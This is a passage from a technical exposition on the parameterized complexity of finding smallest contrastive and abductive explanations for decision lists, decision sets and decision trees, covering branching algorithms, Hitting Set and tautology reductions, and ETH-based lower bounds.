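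The last two rows show some wasted work. Once z has changed, r2 gives the example class 1, so {z} is already a contrastive explanation. The algorithm continues because it searches for a set that makes r4 the deciding rule. Stopping a branch as soon as e_A has the other class, whichever rule decides it, is a small change that avoids this work. The search then never has to branch on a rule of the target's class.

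The example (1, 1, 1) shows why the algorithm has to compare the results for different targets. Rule r1 gives it class 0. For r2 to decide, both x and z have to change, so the smallest set for this target is {x, z}. For r4, the search branches on the features of r1. Changing x is enough, but changing y makes r3 apply, so z has to change too. The search reports {x, z}, {x} and {y, z}, of which {x} is the smallest.

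### Why the search finds a smallest explanation

Every set the search reports is a contrastive explanation. The target's conditions hold after step 1, and the later steps never change a feature in those conditions. When the search reports A, no earlier rule applies to e_A, so the target assigns e_A the other class.

It remains to show that the search doesn't miss the best answer. Let A* be a smallest contrastive explanation with at most k features, and consider the search whose target is the rule that decides e_A*. On at least one branch of this search, A always stays inside A*:

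- At the start, A contains exactly the features on which e violates the target. The target applies to e_A*, so A* must contain all these features, and it cannot contain any other feature of the target.
- Now suppose that A lies inside A* and that some earlier rule r applies to e_A. Since the target decides e_A*, the rule r does not apply to e_A*. It must have a condition, on some feature f, that e_A meets and e_A* violates. The two examples differ on f, so f is in A* but not in A. It doesn't occur in the target either, because both examples meet all the target's conditions. So f is on the list in step 3, and the branch that adds f keeps A inside A*.

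In the second case A is smaller than A*, so it has fewer than k features and the search doesn't abandon the branch. Each round adds a feature, so the branch ends after at most k rounds, and it can only end by reporting a set inside A*. That set is a contrastive explanation, and no contrastive explanation is smaller than A*, so the set is A* itself.

The argument works for any choice of rule in step 3, so an implementation can choose whichever obstructing rule has the fewest usable features.

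As with Hitting Set, the proof assumes only that A* is minimal, so the algorithm finds every minimal contrastive explanation with at most k features if it keeps every reported set instead of only the smallest. Some of the sets it keeps are not minimal, such as {x, z} above. A rejected applicant could then choose the easiest change from several.

Some features cannot change, such as an applicant's date of birth. The search can leave these out of the lists in step 3 and skip every target that would require changing them. Other features depend on each other. If one binary feature means "income above 30,000" and another means "income above 50,000", no real applicant has the second without the first. The search can treat this impossible combination as an extra rule that must not apply, placed before every target. The proof still holds with both adjustments, because every acceptable solution must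 respect the same restrictions.

### The running time

Let the size of the list, ‖L‖, be its number of conditions plus its number of rules. At each node of the search tree, the algorithm scans the list once for an earlier rule that applies, which takes time proportional to ‖L‖. That rule has at most a conditions and A never has more than k features, so the tree has at most a^k leaves and, for a ≥ 2, fewer than 2a^k nodes, as in the search for a hitting set. Since there are at most ‖L‖ targets, the whole algorithm takes time O(a^k · ‖L‖²).

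(The proof by Ordyniak and colleagues says that the branching has depth at most a. This is a slip, since k limits the depth, and their bound of a^k is correct.)

The problem is therefore FPT when parameterised by k + a, both for decision lists and for decision sets.

Consider a list of 100 rules, 50 of which predict the other class, with at most three conditions per rule. For k = 5, the search tree for one target has at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes, so searching all 50 targets takes at most 18,200 passes through the list. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas trying every set of five features takes about 75 million classifications when there are 100 features.

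Longer rules remove this advantage. With 20 conditions in each rule, the bound rises to 3.2 million leaves per target, or 160 million for 50 targets, which is more than the number of five-feature subsets of 100 features. The real search is often smaller than the bound. If e violates s of the target's conditions, step 1 uses s of the k flips, so the search has at most a^(k−s) leaves. The default rule gets no such reduction, because it has no conditions and leaves all k flips to the branching.

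If the search runs with k = 1, 2 and so on until it succeeds, the last round takes most of the time, so the total time depends on the size of the smallest explanation. If the list gives every example the same class, no contrastive explanation exists, and the search continues until k reaches the number of features.

### Why the search needs a target

It may seem simpler to do without targets. Whenever a rule of the original class decides the example, one could branch on the features of that rule, and stop when the class changes. This sometimes fails to find the answer. Take the following list:

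- if x = 1, then class 1
- else if y = 1, then class 0
- else class 0

The example with x = 0 and y = 1 gets class 0 from the second rule. The simpler search can make this rule fail only by changing y. The default rule then applies and also gives class 0. It has no conditions to break, so the search ends without an answer. But {x} is a contrastive explanation, because changing x to 1 makes the first rule apply.

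The simpler search misses {x} because x doesn't occur in either of the rules that decided. Branching on a rule is safe only if every solution has to make that rule fail. The rule that currently decides need not fail, since a solution can make an earlier rule apply instead. Once we fix a target rule, though, every solution for that target has to break at least one condition of every rule before it that applies. In this example, the algorithm takes the first rule as the target, finds that e violates x = 1, and reports {x} immediately.

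Choosing the target rule once, at the start, only multiplies the running time by the number of rules. One choice is enough because only one rule classifies the final example. One could instead try to repair the simpler search by adding a branch for each earlier rule that might apply, but a list can have many such rules, and the search would have to branch on them at every step. This would put the number of rules in the base of the exponential.

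### Satisfying a formula within k flips

With the target fixed, the search is a version of a problem that satisfiability researchers had already studied. The connection is easiest to see in a decision set. If some term applies to e and we want the default class instead, every term has to fail. The decision set for L has the default class 1 and the terms "x = 1 and y = 1" and "y = 0 and z = 1". The first term fails when x = 0 or y = 0, and the second when y = 1 or z = 0. These two conditions are clauses, and we need an assignment that satisfies both and differs from e on as few features as possible. Each term becomes a clause of the same length.

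In the opposite direction, where e has the default class, decision sets are as easy as trees. Making any single term apply changes the class, whether or not other terms apply, so we only have to count the conditions that e violates in each term and take the lowest count.

A decision list gives the same kind of formula for each target. The target's conditions fix the values of some features, and each earlier rule adds a clause on the remaining features.

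Szeider (2011), in *The Parameterized Complexity of k-Flip Local Search for SAT and MAX SAT*, studied this problem as k-Flip SAT: given a formula and an assignment, can changing at most k variables satisfy all the clauses? He was interested in local search, which repeatedly replaces an assignment with a better one nearby. Most practical local search solvers change one variable at a time, because with n variables, about n^k assignments lie within k changes. For clauses of length at most a, Szeider describes a search tree with O(a^k) nodes that branches on which variable of an unsatisfied clause to flip.

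Szeider credits this search to Dantsin, Goerdt and colleagues (2002), who used it to solve the satisfiability problem without random choices. They chose starting assignments so that every possible assignment lies within r flips of at least one, and then searched around each. For clauses with three literals, the method takes about 1.5^n steps, compared with 2^n for trying every assignment. Later deterministic algorithms have lowered the base to about 1.328, according to *Chain, Generalization of Covering Code, and Deterministic Algorithm for k-SAT*. The search around a single starting point is still useful here because the example to be explained is the starting point and k is the radius.

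The branching in the algorithm for decision lists is therefore at least 23 years older than the November 2025 version. Ordyniak and colleagues contributed a way to reduce an ordered list to this type of search by choosing a target.

If we swap 0 and 1 for every feature on which e has the value 1, then e becomes the all-zero assignment and the number of flips equals the number of ones. The task is then to satisfy a formula with as few ones as possible, which is known as Min Ones SAT. In the special case where every term applies to e, each clause requires at least one of its variables to be 1, and the problem is Hitting Set. A flip can never make a satisfied clause fail in this case, but in general a flip that stops one rule can make another apply, as happened with r2 in the trace.

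Szeider also considered k-Flip MAX SAT, which drops the requirement to satisfy every clause and asks whether changing at most k variables can increase the number of satisfied clauses. Without that requirement, the problem is W[1]-hard even when every clause has two literals. A better assignment may leave any particular clause unsatisfied, so a branching search cannot pick an unsatisfied clause and assume that one of its variables must change, which is also why the search without a target failed.

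### Faster searches, and whether they give a smallest explanation

Each target leads to a formula, so a faster algorithm for finding a satisfying assignment near a given one speeds up the search on both decision lists and decision sets. The algorithm must find a solution within k flips whenever one exists, which some of the fastest algorithms do not guarantee.

Moser and Scheder (2010) observe in *A Full Derandomization of Schöning's k-SAT Algorithm* that the search needs only a − 1 branches at each step if every clause that the starting assignment violates has at most a − 1 literals, even if other clauses have a literals. For decision lists, this holds because a rule that applies to e_A but not to e must contain a feature in A. The search cannot flip that feature again, so at most a − 1 of the rule's features are left to try.

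A step can therefore have all a branches only when it breaks a rule that applied to e from the start, and once broken, such a rule never applies again on the same branch. If m ≤ k rules before the target apply to e, the search tree has at most a^m · (a − 1)^(k−m) leaves. With three conditions per rule, k = 5 and m = 1, the bound is 3 · 2^4 = 48 leaves instead of 3^5 = 243. If the target comes before the rule that decided e, no rule before the target applies to e, so m = 0 and the bound is 2^5 = 32. The full a^k bound is necessary only when e meets the conditions of many rules at once.

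Faster algorithms exist for rules with at most three conditions. *Using Constraint Satisfaction To Improve Deterministic 3-SAT* (Kutzkov and Scheder, 2010) lists successive improvements on the plain bound of 3^k. Dantsin and colleagues reduced the base from 3 to 2.848, Brueggemann and Kern to 2.792, Scheder to 2.733, and Kutzkov and Scheder to 2.562. All these algorithms look for an assignment within the allowed number of flips, so they can find smallest contrastive explanations.

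Part of Kutzkov and Scheder's improvement is easy to describe in terms of rules. Suppose two rules with three conditions each both apply to the current example and share exactly one feature. One flip of the shared feature stops both rules. A solution that doesn't flip it must flip one of the other two features in each rule, which gives four combinations of two flips each. If T(k) is the largest possible number of leaves with k flips left, then T(k) ≤ T(k − 1) + 4T(k − 2). This grows like 2.562^k, where 2.562 is the larger root of x² = x + 4. If the rules share two features, the bound improves to about 2.415^k.

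Rules that share no features need a different method. If there are exactly as many of these rules as flips left, every solution must flip exactly one feature in each rule. Kutzkov and Scheder then replace each rule with a three-valued variable that records which feature to flip, and solve the resulting problem in about 2.077^k steps. If there are fewer rules than flips, some flips remain for other features, and a more complicated version of the method takes about 2.533^k steps.

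For k = 10, these bounds give about 12,000 leaves instead of 59,049, not counting the extra work at each step. The gain is modest for explanations short enough to read, and the plain search will usually be the better choice because it is much easier to implement.

The main algorithm of Moser and Scheder has an even lower base, but it may not give a smallest explanation. It builds on a randomised method by Uwe Schöning, which repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables at random. If some satisfying assignment lies r flips away, each run finds one with probability at least (a − 1)^(−r). This is higher than the a^(−r) chance of guessing every flip correctly, because the method can recover from wrong flips. Moser and Scheder removed the randomness with almost no increase in running time, which is (a − 1 + ε)^r for any ε > 0, or close to 2^r when a = 3.

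Moser and Scheder's algorithm takes a large block of t unsatisfied clauses that share no variables. There are a^t ways to flip one variable in each clause, but the algorithm tries only a selection of them, chosen so that at least one agrees with the nearby solution on all but t/a of the clauses. Wrong flips move the assignment away from that solution, so t flips are guaranteed to bring it closer by only t − 2t/a. With a = 3, it takes three flips to get one step closer. The algorithm may also end at a different satisfying assignment, up to roughly 3r flips from the start. Moser and Scheder explicitly allow this, since any satisfying assignment solves SAT. But someone who asks what to change in a loan application might get a valid answer with 15 changes when 5 were enough.

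The search also works for features with more than two values, such as employment type. If each feature has d possible values, each step chooses a feature and a new value for it, which gives up to a(d − 1) branches. The corresponding search for formulas takes (a(d − 1))^k steps times a polynomial, according to *Using a Skewed Hamming Distance to Speed Up Deterministic Local Search* (2010). With three conditions per rule, four values per feature and k = 5, that is 9^5 = 59,049 leaves per target. Encoding each value as a separate binary feature would keep the number of branches at a, but changing the employment type would then count as two flips. The search could also produce an applicant with two types of employment or none.

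## Why a small explanation size is not enough by itself

The branching search takes about a^k steps, so it is fast only when the rules are short. Ordyniak and colleagues show that an algorithm that finds small explanations quickly for rules of any length is unlikely to exist. They reduce Hitting Set to the problem of flipping a decision list's decision, so such an algorithm would also solve Hitting Set quickly, and Hitting Set is W[2]-hard when k is the only parameter.

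### From sets to rules

The reduction creates one feature for each element. Each set becomes a rule that assigns class 1 if all the features of the set are 1, and the default rule assigns class 0. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} give this list:

- if f1 = 1 and f2 = 1, then class 1
- else if f2 = 1 and f3 = 1, then class 1
- else if f3 = 1 and f4 = 1, then class 1
- else class 0

We can think of the features as risk factors and class 1 as a refused loan. Each rule refuses applicants with a certain combination of risk factors. An applicant who has every risk factor wants to know the smallest number they must get rid of to be approved.

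This applicant is the all-ones example, (1, 1, 1, 1), which gets class 1. Its class changes to 0 only if every rule before the default fails, and a rule fails if any of its features changes to 0. So a set of features is a contrastive explanation exactly when it contains a feature from every rule, that is, when the corresponding elements hit every set.

For k = 2 there are six pairs to try.

| Features changed | New example | Rule that still assigns class 1 | Class |
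|---|---|---|---|
| f1, f2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | f3 and f4 | 1 |
| f1, f3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | none | 0 |
| f1, f4 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | f2 and f3 | 1 |
| f2, f3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | none | 0 |
| f2, f4 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | none | 0 |
| f3, f4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | f1 and f2 | 1 |

The three pairs that work are the hitting sets of size two. No single feature is enough, because {1, 2} and {3, 4} share no element.

The reduction writes down each set once and keeps k the same, so finding a smallest contrastive explanation for a decision list is W[2]-hard when parameterised by k. The same holds for decision sets, because all the rules before the default in the constructed list assign the same class. The problem is still in XP, because an algorithm can try every set of k features.

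Each rule has as many conditions as the set it came from has elements. The default rule is the only possible target for the branching search on this list, so the search picks a rule that still applies and branches on its features. This is exactly the branching algorithm for Hitting Set. If we could remove the rule length a from the running time, we could also remove the set size d from the running time for Hitting Set.

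Short rules aren't enough by themselves either. If every set has two elements, the problem is Vertex Cover, so finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-hard even when no rule has more than two conditions. (With one condition per rule it is easy, because the search never has a choice.)

### From W[1] to W[2]

The 2024 version of the work proved only W[1]-hardness, by a reduction from Multicoloured Clique. In this variant of Clique, every vertex has one of k colours, no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour.

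Ordyniak and colleagues created a feature for each vertex and a decision set with default class 1. The decision set has a term for every two vertices without an edge between them, which applies when both features are 1, and a term for every colour, which applies when all the features of that colour are 0. The all-zero example gets class 0 because the colour terms apply. Reaching class 1 requires changing at least one feature of each colour to 1 without choosing two vertices that lack an edge. With only k changes, the chosen vertices must form a clique.

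The reduction from Hitting Set replaced this proof in 2025. It is simpler and depends on a weaker assumption. W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1], whereas W[2]-hardness does so if FPT ≠ W[2], which could be true even if FPT = W[1]. If someone found an FPT algorithm for Clique, the 2025 proof would still be a reason to think these explanations are hard to find, but the 2024 proof would not. A weaker assumption matters more now that several other hardness assumptions have turned out to be false.

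The problem belongs to W[2], so the result cannot be strengthened to W[3]-hardness unless W[2] = W[3]. To show membership, we use the fact that W[2] contains the problem of deciding whether a formula with clauses of any length has a satisfying assignment with exactly k ones. Each target rule in a decision list gives such a formula, as in the previous section. We combine these formulas by adding one variable per target, requiring at least one of these variables to be 1, and making each target's clauses apply only if its variable is 1. We then look for a satisfying assignment of the combined formula with at most k + 1 ones. Adding k variables that occur in no clause lets us require exactly k + 1 ones instead.

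### Abductive explanations from the same list

The all-zero example gets class 0 from the default rule. An abductive explanation for it is a set S of features whose zeros guarantee class 0. Each rule applies only if all its features are 1, so the zeros in S block a rule exactly when S contains one of its features. S is therefore an abductive explanation exactly when it hits every set.

The answers match those for the all-ones example because changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never change the class from 1 to 0 in this list. To find out whether the zeros in S guarantee class 0, we only need to check the example that is 0 on S and 1 everywhere else. Flipping S in the all-ones example gives the same example.

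Global explanations work the same way. A partial assignment forces class 0 only if it blocks every rule, and only zeros can block a rule. One list therefore encodes Hitting Set in four ways, shown here for the hitting set {2, 3}.

| Kind of explanation | What it explains | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrastive | Class 1 of (1, 1, 1, 1) | Change f2 and f3 |
| Local abductive | Class 0 of (0, 0, 0, 0) | Keep f2 and f3 |
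| Global abductive | Class 0 | f2 = 0, f3 = 0 |
| Global contrastive | Class 1 | f2 = 0, f3 = 0 |

All four problems are therefore W[2]-hard for decision lists and decision sets. (For all but the local contrastive problem, the full truth is worse, since it is coNP-hard even to decide whether zero features suffice.)

The difficulty depends on the class. A smallest global abductive explanation for class 1 is easy to find in this list, because the conditions of the shortest rule always form one. If a partial assignment forces class 1, some rule must apply even when all the other features are 0, so the assignment must contain all the conditions of that rule.

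### A tree that accepts only the listed vectors

Decision trees need a different construction because we can't always turn the list above into a small tree. When the sets are disjoint pairs, the reduction produces the kind of decision set given in the previous section, with m terms on separate pairs of features, for which every tree has at least 2^m leaves. If we could always turn the list into a small tree, we could solve Hitting Set in polynomial time, because we can find a smallest contrastive explanation for a tree in polynomial time.

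However, a small tree can give class 1 to a short list of examples and class 0 to all others. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} become the examples 1100, 0110 and 0011. The tree tests f1, f2, f3 and f4 in order and stops with class 0 as soon as the values read so far rule out all three. If f1 = 1, only 1100 can still match, so the tree checks that f2 = 1, f3 = 0 and f4 = 0, and gives class 0 as soon as a check fails. The tree has nine tests and ten leaves, three of them with class 1. For m sets over n elements, it has at most 2mn + 1 nodes.

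The all-zero example gets class 0. Fixing the features in a set S at 0 guarantees this class exactly when every listed example has a 1 on some feature in S, so S must again hit every set. Fixing f2 and f3 at 0 excludes all three examples, but fixing f1 and f4 at 0 does not exclude 0110.

This is essentially the reduction for anchors, with the sample built into the model. The tree gives the listed examples the opposite class to the all-zero example and gives everything else the same class as it, so the anchors and the abductive explanations are the same.

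Finding a smallest abductive explanation for a tree is therefore NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterised by k. Barceló and colleagues had already proved NP-hardness by a reduction from Dominating Set on directed acyclic graphs. The newer construction also shows that the problem stays hard even if every path tests the features in the same order.

For decision trees, the problem is in XP because we can try each of the roughly n^k sets of k features and check it in polynomial time. To check a set, we delete every branch that contradicts the fixed values and see whether all the remaining leaves have the right class.

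Conversely, we can turn any tree into an instance of Hitting Set. Each leaf of the other class gives the set of features on which the example violates a condition on the path to that leaf. An abductive explanation must rule out all these leaves, so it must contain a feature from each set. In the tree for the list L from the first section, the two sets for e = (0, 0, 1) are {z} and {y}, so the smallest abductive explanation is {y, z}. The smallest of these sets is a smallest contrastive explanation.

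*Efficiently Enumerating Hitting Sets of Hypergraphs Arising in Data Profiling* (2018) lists Hitting Set as W[2]-complete, so the abductive problem for trees is W[2]-complete too. The translation also makes the branching algorithm for Hitting Set practical on shallow trees, because no set is larger than the depth of the tree. With depth 6 and k = 4, the search has at most 1,296 branches, regardless of the number of features. The trees in the hardness proof are as deep as the number of features, which is unusual for trees meant for people to read.

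### Subset-modelling and set-modelling

Ordyniak and colleagues extract a general property from each of the two constructions. Both concern a family of sets of features and a chosen class c:

- A type of model is *subset-modelling* if, for every family, we can build in polynomial time a model that gives class c to exactly those examples in which all the features of some set in the family are 1. Other features may be 1 as well.
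- It is *set-modelling* if we can do the same for the examples in which the features with value 1 are exactly those of some set in the family.

All four explanation problems are NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterised by k, for any type of model that is subset-modelling. Being set-modelling implies this hardness only for local abductive explanations. Decision lists and decision sets are subset-modelling. They are also set-modelling, because a term can specify the value of every feature. Decision trees are set-modelling but not subset-modelling.

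These properties let us prove hardness for a new type of model without a new reduction. Neural networks have both because any Boolean circuit can be converted into an equivalent network in polynomial time, as Barceló and colleagues show. Linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold t, have neither. For the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, accepting 1100 and 0011 requires w1 + w2 ≥ t and w3 + w4 ≥ t, so the four weights add up to at least 2t. But rejecting 1010 and 0101 requires w1 + w3 < t and w2 + w4 < t, so they add up to less than 2t. This is consistent with the earlier finding that smallest explanations of both local kinds can be found in polynomial time for linear models.

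### Global explanations of trees

A global abductive explanation for class 0 in a decision tree is a partial assignment under which only leaves of class 0 are reachable. Finding a smallest one is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the explanation size k, but nobody has proved that it is NP-hard.

The tree of listed examples doesn't help here, because a global explanation can use either value of a feature. In the tree for 1100, 0110 and 0011, the assignment f1 = 1, f4 = 1 matches none of the three examples and so forces class 0, although {1, 4} is not a hitting set. We can always find a short assignment of this kind by fixing a feature to the value that at most half of the listed examples have, then repeating this with the examples that remain. For 1,000 sets, ten features are enough, even if the smallest hitting set has hundreds of elements.

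Ordyniak and colleagues start from Multicoloured Clique instead, with one feature for each vertex. For every ordered pair of different colours i and j, they build a small tree that gives class 1 in two cases:

- All the features of colour i are 0.
- Exactly one vertex v of colour i has the value 1, and all the neighbours of v with colour j have the value 0.

Suppose an assignment to k features forces class 0 in all these small trees. It must set a feature of every colour to 1, since otherwise all the features of some colour could be 0. This uses all k features, so the assignment chooses exactly one vertex of each colour. Any two chosen vertices must be adjacent, since otherwise the second case could occur. The chosen vertices therefore form a clique. Conversely, setting the features of such a clique to 1 forces class 0 in every small tree.

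The remaining task is to join the k(k − 1) small trees into one tree so that a global explanation has to account for all of them. Attaching them to the leaves of a tree that tests new dummy features does not ensure this, because an explanation could cut off about half of the small trees by fixing only the dummy feature at the root.

Copying prevents this shortcut. The final tree begins with k levels of dummy tests, which lead to 2^k ends. Each end has its own copy of the whole collection, joined by further dummy features that occur nowhere else. If an explanation fixes x of the dummy features in the top k levels, at least 2^(k−x) copies remain reachable. The explanation's other k − x features can affect the dummy tests of at most k − x copies. Since 2^(k−x) is larger than k − x, at least one reachable copy is unaffected, and the explanation must force class 0 in all of that copy's small trees.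 This takes k vertex features, so the explanation has none left for dummy features.

The final tree has on the order of 2^k · k² · n² nodes for a graph with n vertices. An FPT reduction may take this long, because its running time can be a polynomial multiplied by any computable function of k. Proving NP-hardness requires a reduction that runs in polynomial time even when k grows with n, and this one doesn't. It makes 1,024 copies for k = 10 and more than 10^30 for k = 100.

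The reduction still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the explanations, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. Building the tree and running such an algorithm on it would solve Multicoloured Clique in time polynomial in 2^k · n. That would be an FPT algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem.

Ordyniak and colleagues say this situation is rare for natural problems, because most reductions that prove W[1]-hardness run in polynomial time and so also prove NP-hardness.

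If a tree from the reduction has N nodes, then k is at most log2 N, so trying all assignments to at most k features takes N^O(log N) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. If a polynomial-time reduction from an NP-complete problem produced only trees with such a small k, every problem in NP could be solved in this kind of running time. Even the new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than that, so a proof of NP-hardness would probably have to use trees whose smallest global explanations are much larger than log2 N. For example, a tree that assigns class 0 only when all n features are 1 needs just n tests, but every global explanation for class 0 has n features.

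### How far the exponent could fall

W[2]-hardness does not rule out algorithms much faster than n^k. For example, an algorithm that takes n^√k steps would not be FPT, but for k = 25 it would need n^5 steps instead of n^25. Researchers turned to stronger assumptions to rule out such improvements. Marx (2022), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, describes the ideal outcome as showing that the best known algorithms are essentially optimal.

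The usual assumption was ETH, and Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, survey the results that researchers derived from it. One consequence was the n^o(k) bound for Clique. To transfer this bound to decision lists, we need reductions that keep k the same, or at least proportional. If a reduction turned k into k², the bound would shrink to n^o(√k). Three steps lead from Clique to decision lists, and none of them changes k:

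1. From Clique to Multicoloured Clique. Make k copies of every vertex, one in each colour, and join two copies of different colours if the original vertices are adjacent.
2. From Multicoloured Clique to Hitting Set. The elements are the vertices. For each colour, add the set of all vertices of that colour. For any two vertices u and v of different colours with no edge between them, add the set of all the other vertices of those two colours. A hitting set with k elements must contain one vertex of each colour, and it misses the set for u and v exactly when it contains both.
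3. From Hitting Set to a decision list, as above.

Under ETH, no algorithm finds a smallest contrastive explanation in time f(k) · n^o(k), where n is the number of features. Each rule in the reduction has at most n conditions, and the size of the list is polynomial in n, so an algorithm with running time f(k) · a^o(k) · ‖L‖^c would violate the same bound. The faster searches in the previous section lower the base of a^k a little, but the exponent must still grow in proportion to k.

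The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) gives a tighter bound. It states that as clauses get longer, the time needed to solve satisfiability approaches 2^n, the time needed to try every assignment. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Weak Backdoor Set Detection* (2013) recalls that, under SETH, no algorithm solves Dominating Set in time O(n^(k−ε)) for any ε > 0, and transfers this bound to Hitting Set with at most as many sets as elements. For decision lists, this rules out a running time of a^((1−δ)k) · ‖L‖^c for any δ > 0, because the list has size at most about n², so for large k the saving of n^(δk) would outweigh the factor n^(2c).

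Both bounds are now unsupported, because algorithms such as the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH. The reductions remain correct, so any other assumption that implies the n^o(k) bound for Clique, such as the grid hypothesis that Molter discusses, also implies it for decision lists. The W[2]-hardness results do not depend on ETH.

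The new algorithms do not contradict the n^o(k) bound, because their running time depends on the number of variables, not the size of the solution. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) applies OpenAI's version to a variant of Hitting Set in which the chosen elements must hit every set exactly once, with no limit on how many are chosen. For r elements, the algorithm takes 2^o(r) steps times a polynomial in the input size, even if the sets are large.

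Large sets are an obstacle because OpenAI's algorithm needs clauses of bounded length. Chen and colleagues get round this by building two formulas with short clauses and subtracting their numbers of solutions. To handle h long clauses, they add variables z0 to zh to both formulas and require z(j−1) = zj whenever some literal of the j-th clause is true, which takes only short clauses. Both formulas set z0 = 0, but the first sets zh = 0 and the second sets zh = 1. If an assignment satisfies all h clauses, every z variable must be 0, so the assignment counts once in the first formula and not in the second. If it violates the j-th clause, z(j−1) and zj may differ. Flipping zj and every later z variable then matches each solution of one formula with a solution of the other, so the two counts for that assignment cancel. The difference between the total counts is therefore the number of assignments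 that satisfy all the long clauses.

The same method works for contrastive explanations. For each target in a decision list with n features and m rules, "every earlier rule fails" can be written as at most m long clauses. Chen and colleagues also show how to express a limit such as "at most k changes" with a number of extra variables proportional to n. This gives an algorithm that takes 2^o(n+m) steps times a polynomial, for any k and any rule length. The algorithm doesn't help with short explanations, because trying every set of features when k = 5 takes only about n^5 steps, which grows far more slowly.

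## Why guaranteeing a decision is harder than flipping it

We can show that an applicant would get the loan with a different income and age by running the model once on the changed application. To show that income and age guarantee the refusal, we have to show that the model refuses every possible application with the same income and age. With 100 binary features, two of them fixed, there are 2^98 such applications, or about 3 × 10^29.

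This gap is wider for short explanations. Only 4,950 examples differ from a given one on exactly two of 100 features, so a program can easily try them all to find a flip. A guarantee with two features leaves the other 98 free to vary. The fewer features a guarantee contains, the more examples it covers, which makes it more informative and harder to check.

Guarantees are easier to check in some models, such as linear ones. To check a guarantee of class 1 in a linear model, we only have to look at the worst case, in which each free feature takes the value that makes the weighted sum smaller. If the sum still reaches the threshold, the fixed features guarantee class 1. Barceló and colleagues find a smallest guarantee by fixing the features that raise this worst-case sum the most until it reaches the threshold. In a decision list, we can't find the worst case feature by feature, because the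 effect of a feature's value depends on which rules the other features block.

### Tautologies as decision sets

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a collection of terms. It is true on an assignment if at least one term applies, and it is a tautology if it is true on every assignment. Recognising tautologies is the problem mentioned earlier that is coNP-hard even with three conditions per term. Ordyniak and colleagues turn this problem into a question about explanations:

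1. Check whether some term applies to the all-zero example. If none does, the formula is not a tautology and we can stop.
2. Otherwise, build a decision set with the terms of the formula and the default class 0. The all-zero example gets class 1.
3. Ask whether the all-zero example has an abductive explanation with k = 0 features.

The empty set fixes no features, so it guarantees class 1 only if every example gets class 1. This happens exactly when the formula is a tautology.

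For example, take these five terms:

- x = 1 and y = 0
- y = 1 and z = 0
- z = 1 and x = 0
- x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0
- x = 1, y = 1 and z = 1

The three short terms cover the six examples whose values are not all equal, and the two long ones cover (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Every example therefore gets class 1, and the empty set explains the class of (0, 0, 0). If we delete the last term, (1, 1, 1) gets the default class, and the empty set no longer explains the class of (0, 0, 0), although any single feature does. We can see this at once with three features, but no known method always finds an uncovered example quickly when there are hundreds of features and thousands of terms.

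In the lists that encoded Hitting Set, a single example was always the worst case, so the only difficulty was choosing the features. Here there are no features to choose, and the check itself is hard.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation is therefore coNP-hard for decision sets, and so for decision lists, even when k = 0 and a = 3. This makes the problem para-coNP-hard when parameterised by k, a or k + a, so it is not in XP unless P = NP. In contrast, finding a smallest contrastive explanation is FPT when parameterised by k + a. The global problems are just as hard as finding a smallest abductive explanation, because the empty assignment forces class 1, and excludes class 0, exactly when the formula is a tautology.

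Checking whether a set of features guarantees a decision list's output becomes hard once rules can have three conditions. To check a guarantee, we can take each rule of the other class as a target and ask whether some choice of the free features makes it the deciding rule. Every earlier rule must then fail, which gives one clause per rule. If no rule has more than two conditions, as in the list L, the clauses have at most two literals, and we can decide whether they are satisfiable in polynomial time. We can then try all sets of k features, so finding a guarantee of size k is in XP. It remains NP-hard, by a reduction from Vertex Cover.

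For decision sets, the result is less damaging than it sounds. Any term that applies already guarantees the decision, so in the reduction an explanation with at most three features can be read directly from such a term. The hard part is deciding whether fewer features would be enough.

Explanations are even easier to find for examples in the default class of a decision set. As with the leaves of a tree, each term gives the set of features on which the example violates it, and the explanations are the hitting sets of this family. No set has more than a features, so the branching algorithm finds a smallest explanation with at most a^k branches. Neither shortcut works for decision lists in general, because the deciding rule may not guarantee the class and rules for both classes can come before it.

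### Does the model ever change its answer?

The reduction asks whether a model gives every example the same class. Ordyniak and colleagues trace many of their hardness results back to this question. If a model gives the all-zero example class c, the following statements are equivalent:

- Every example gets class c.
- The empty set is an abductive explanation for the all-zero example.
- The all-zero example has no contrastive explanation of any size.
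- The empty assignment is a global abductive explanation for c and a global contrastive explanation for the other class.

We can tell whether a decision tree without contradictory paths gives every example the same class by checking the labels of its leaves. For decision sets and lists, the tautology reduction shows that this is hard to determine. Finding even one contrastive explanation, of any size, is therefore NP-hard for rules with three conditions.

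This is consistent with the fast search for small contrastive explanations. That search takes about a^k steps, and without a limit on size, k can be as large as the number of features. With three conditions per rule and 100 features, the bound becomes 3^100. The search is fast when changing a few features is enough to change the class, but some examples may need many changes. For example, suppose a decision set has the default class 0 and one term "f = 0" for each feature f. Only the all-ones example gets class 0, so changing the class of the all-zero example requires changing every feature.

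Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a decision list ever assigns a given class is NP-complete, using a reduction from satisfiability. For each clause, they create a rule that applies when the clause is false and assigns class 0. The default rule assigns class 1, so an example gets class 1 exactly when it satisfies every clause.

They call the same question trivial for decision sets, but they give each class its own terms, so an example reaches a class by satisfying any one of its terms. The list in their own proof has only one class before the default, so it is a decision set as defined here, and the hard question is whether any example reaches the default. Their claim therefore does not contradict Ordyniak and colleagues.

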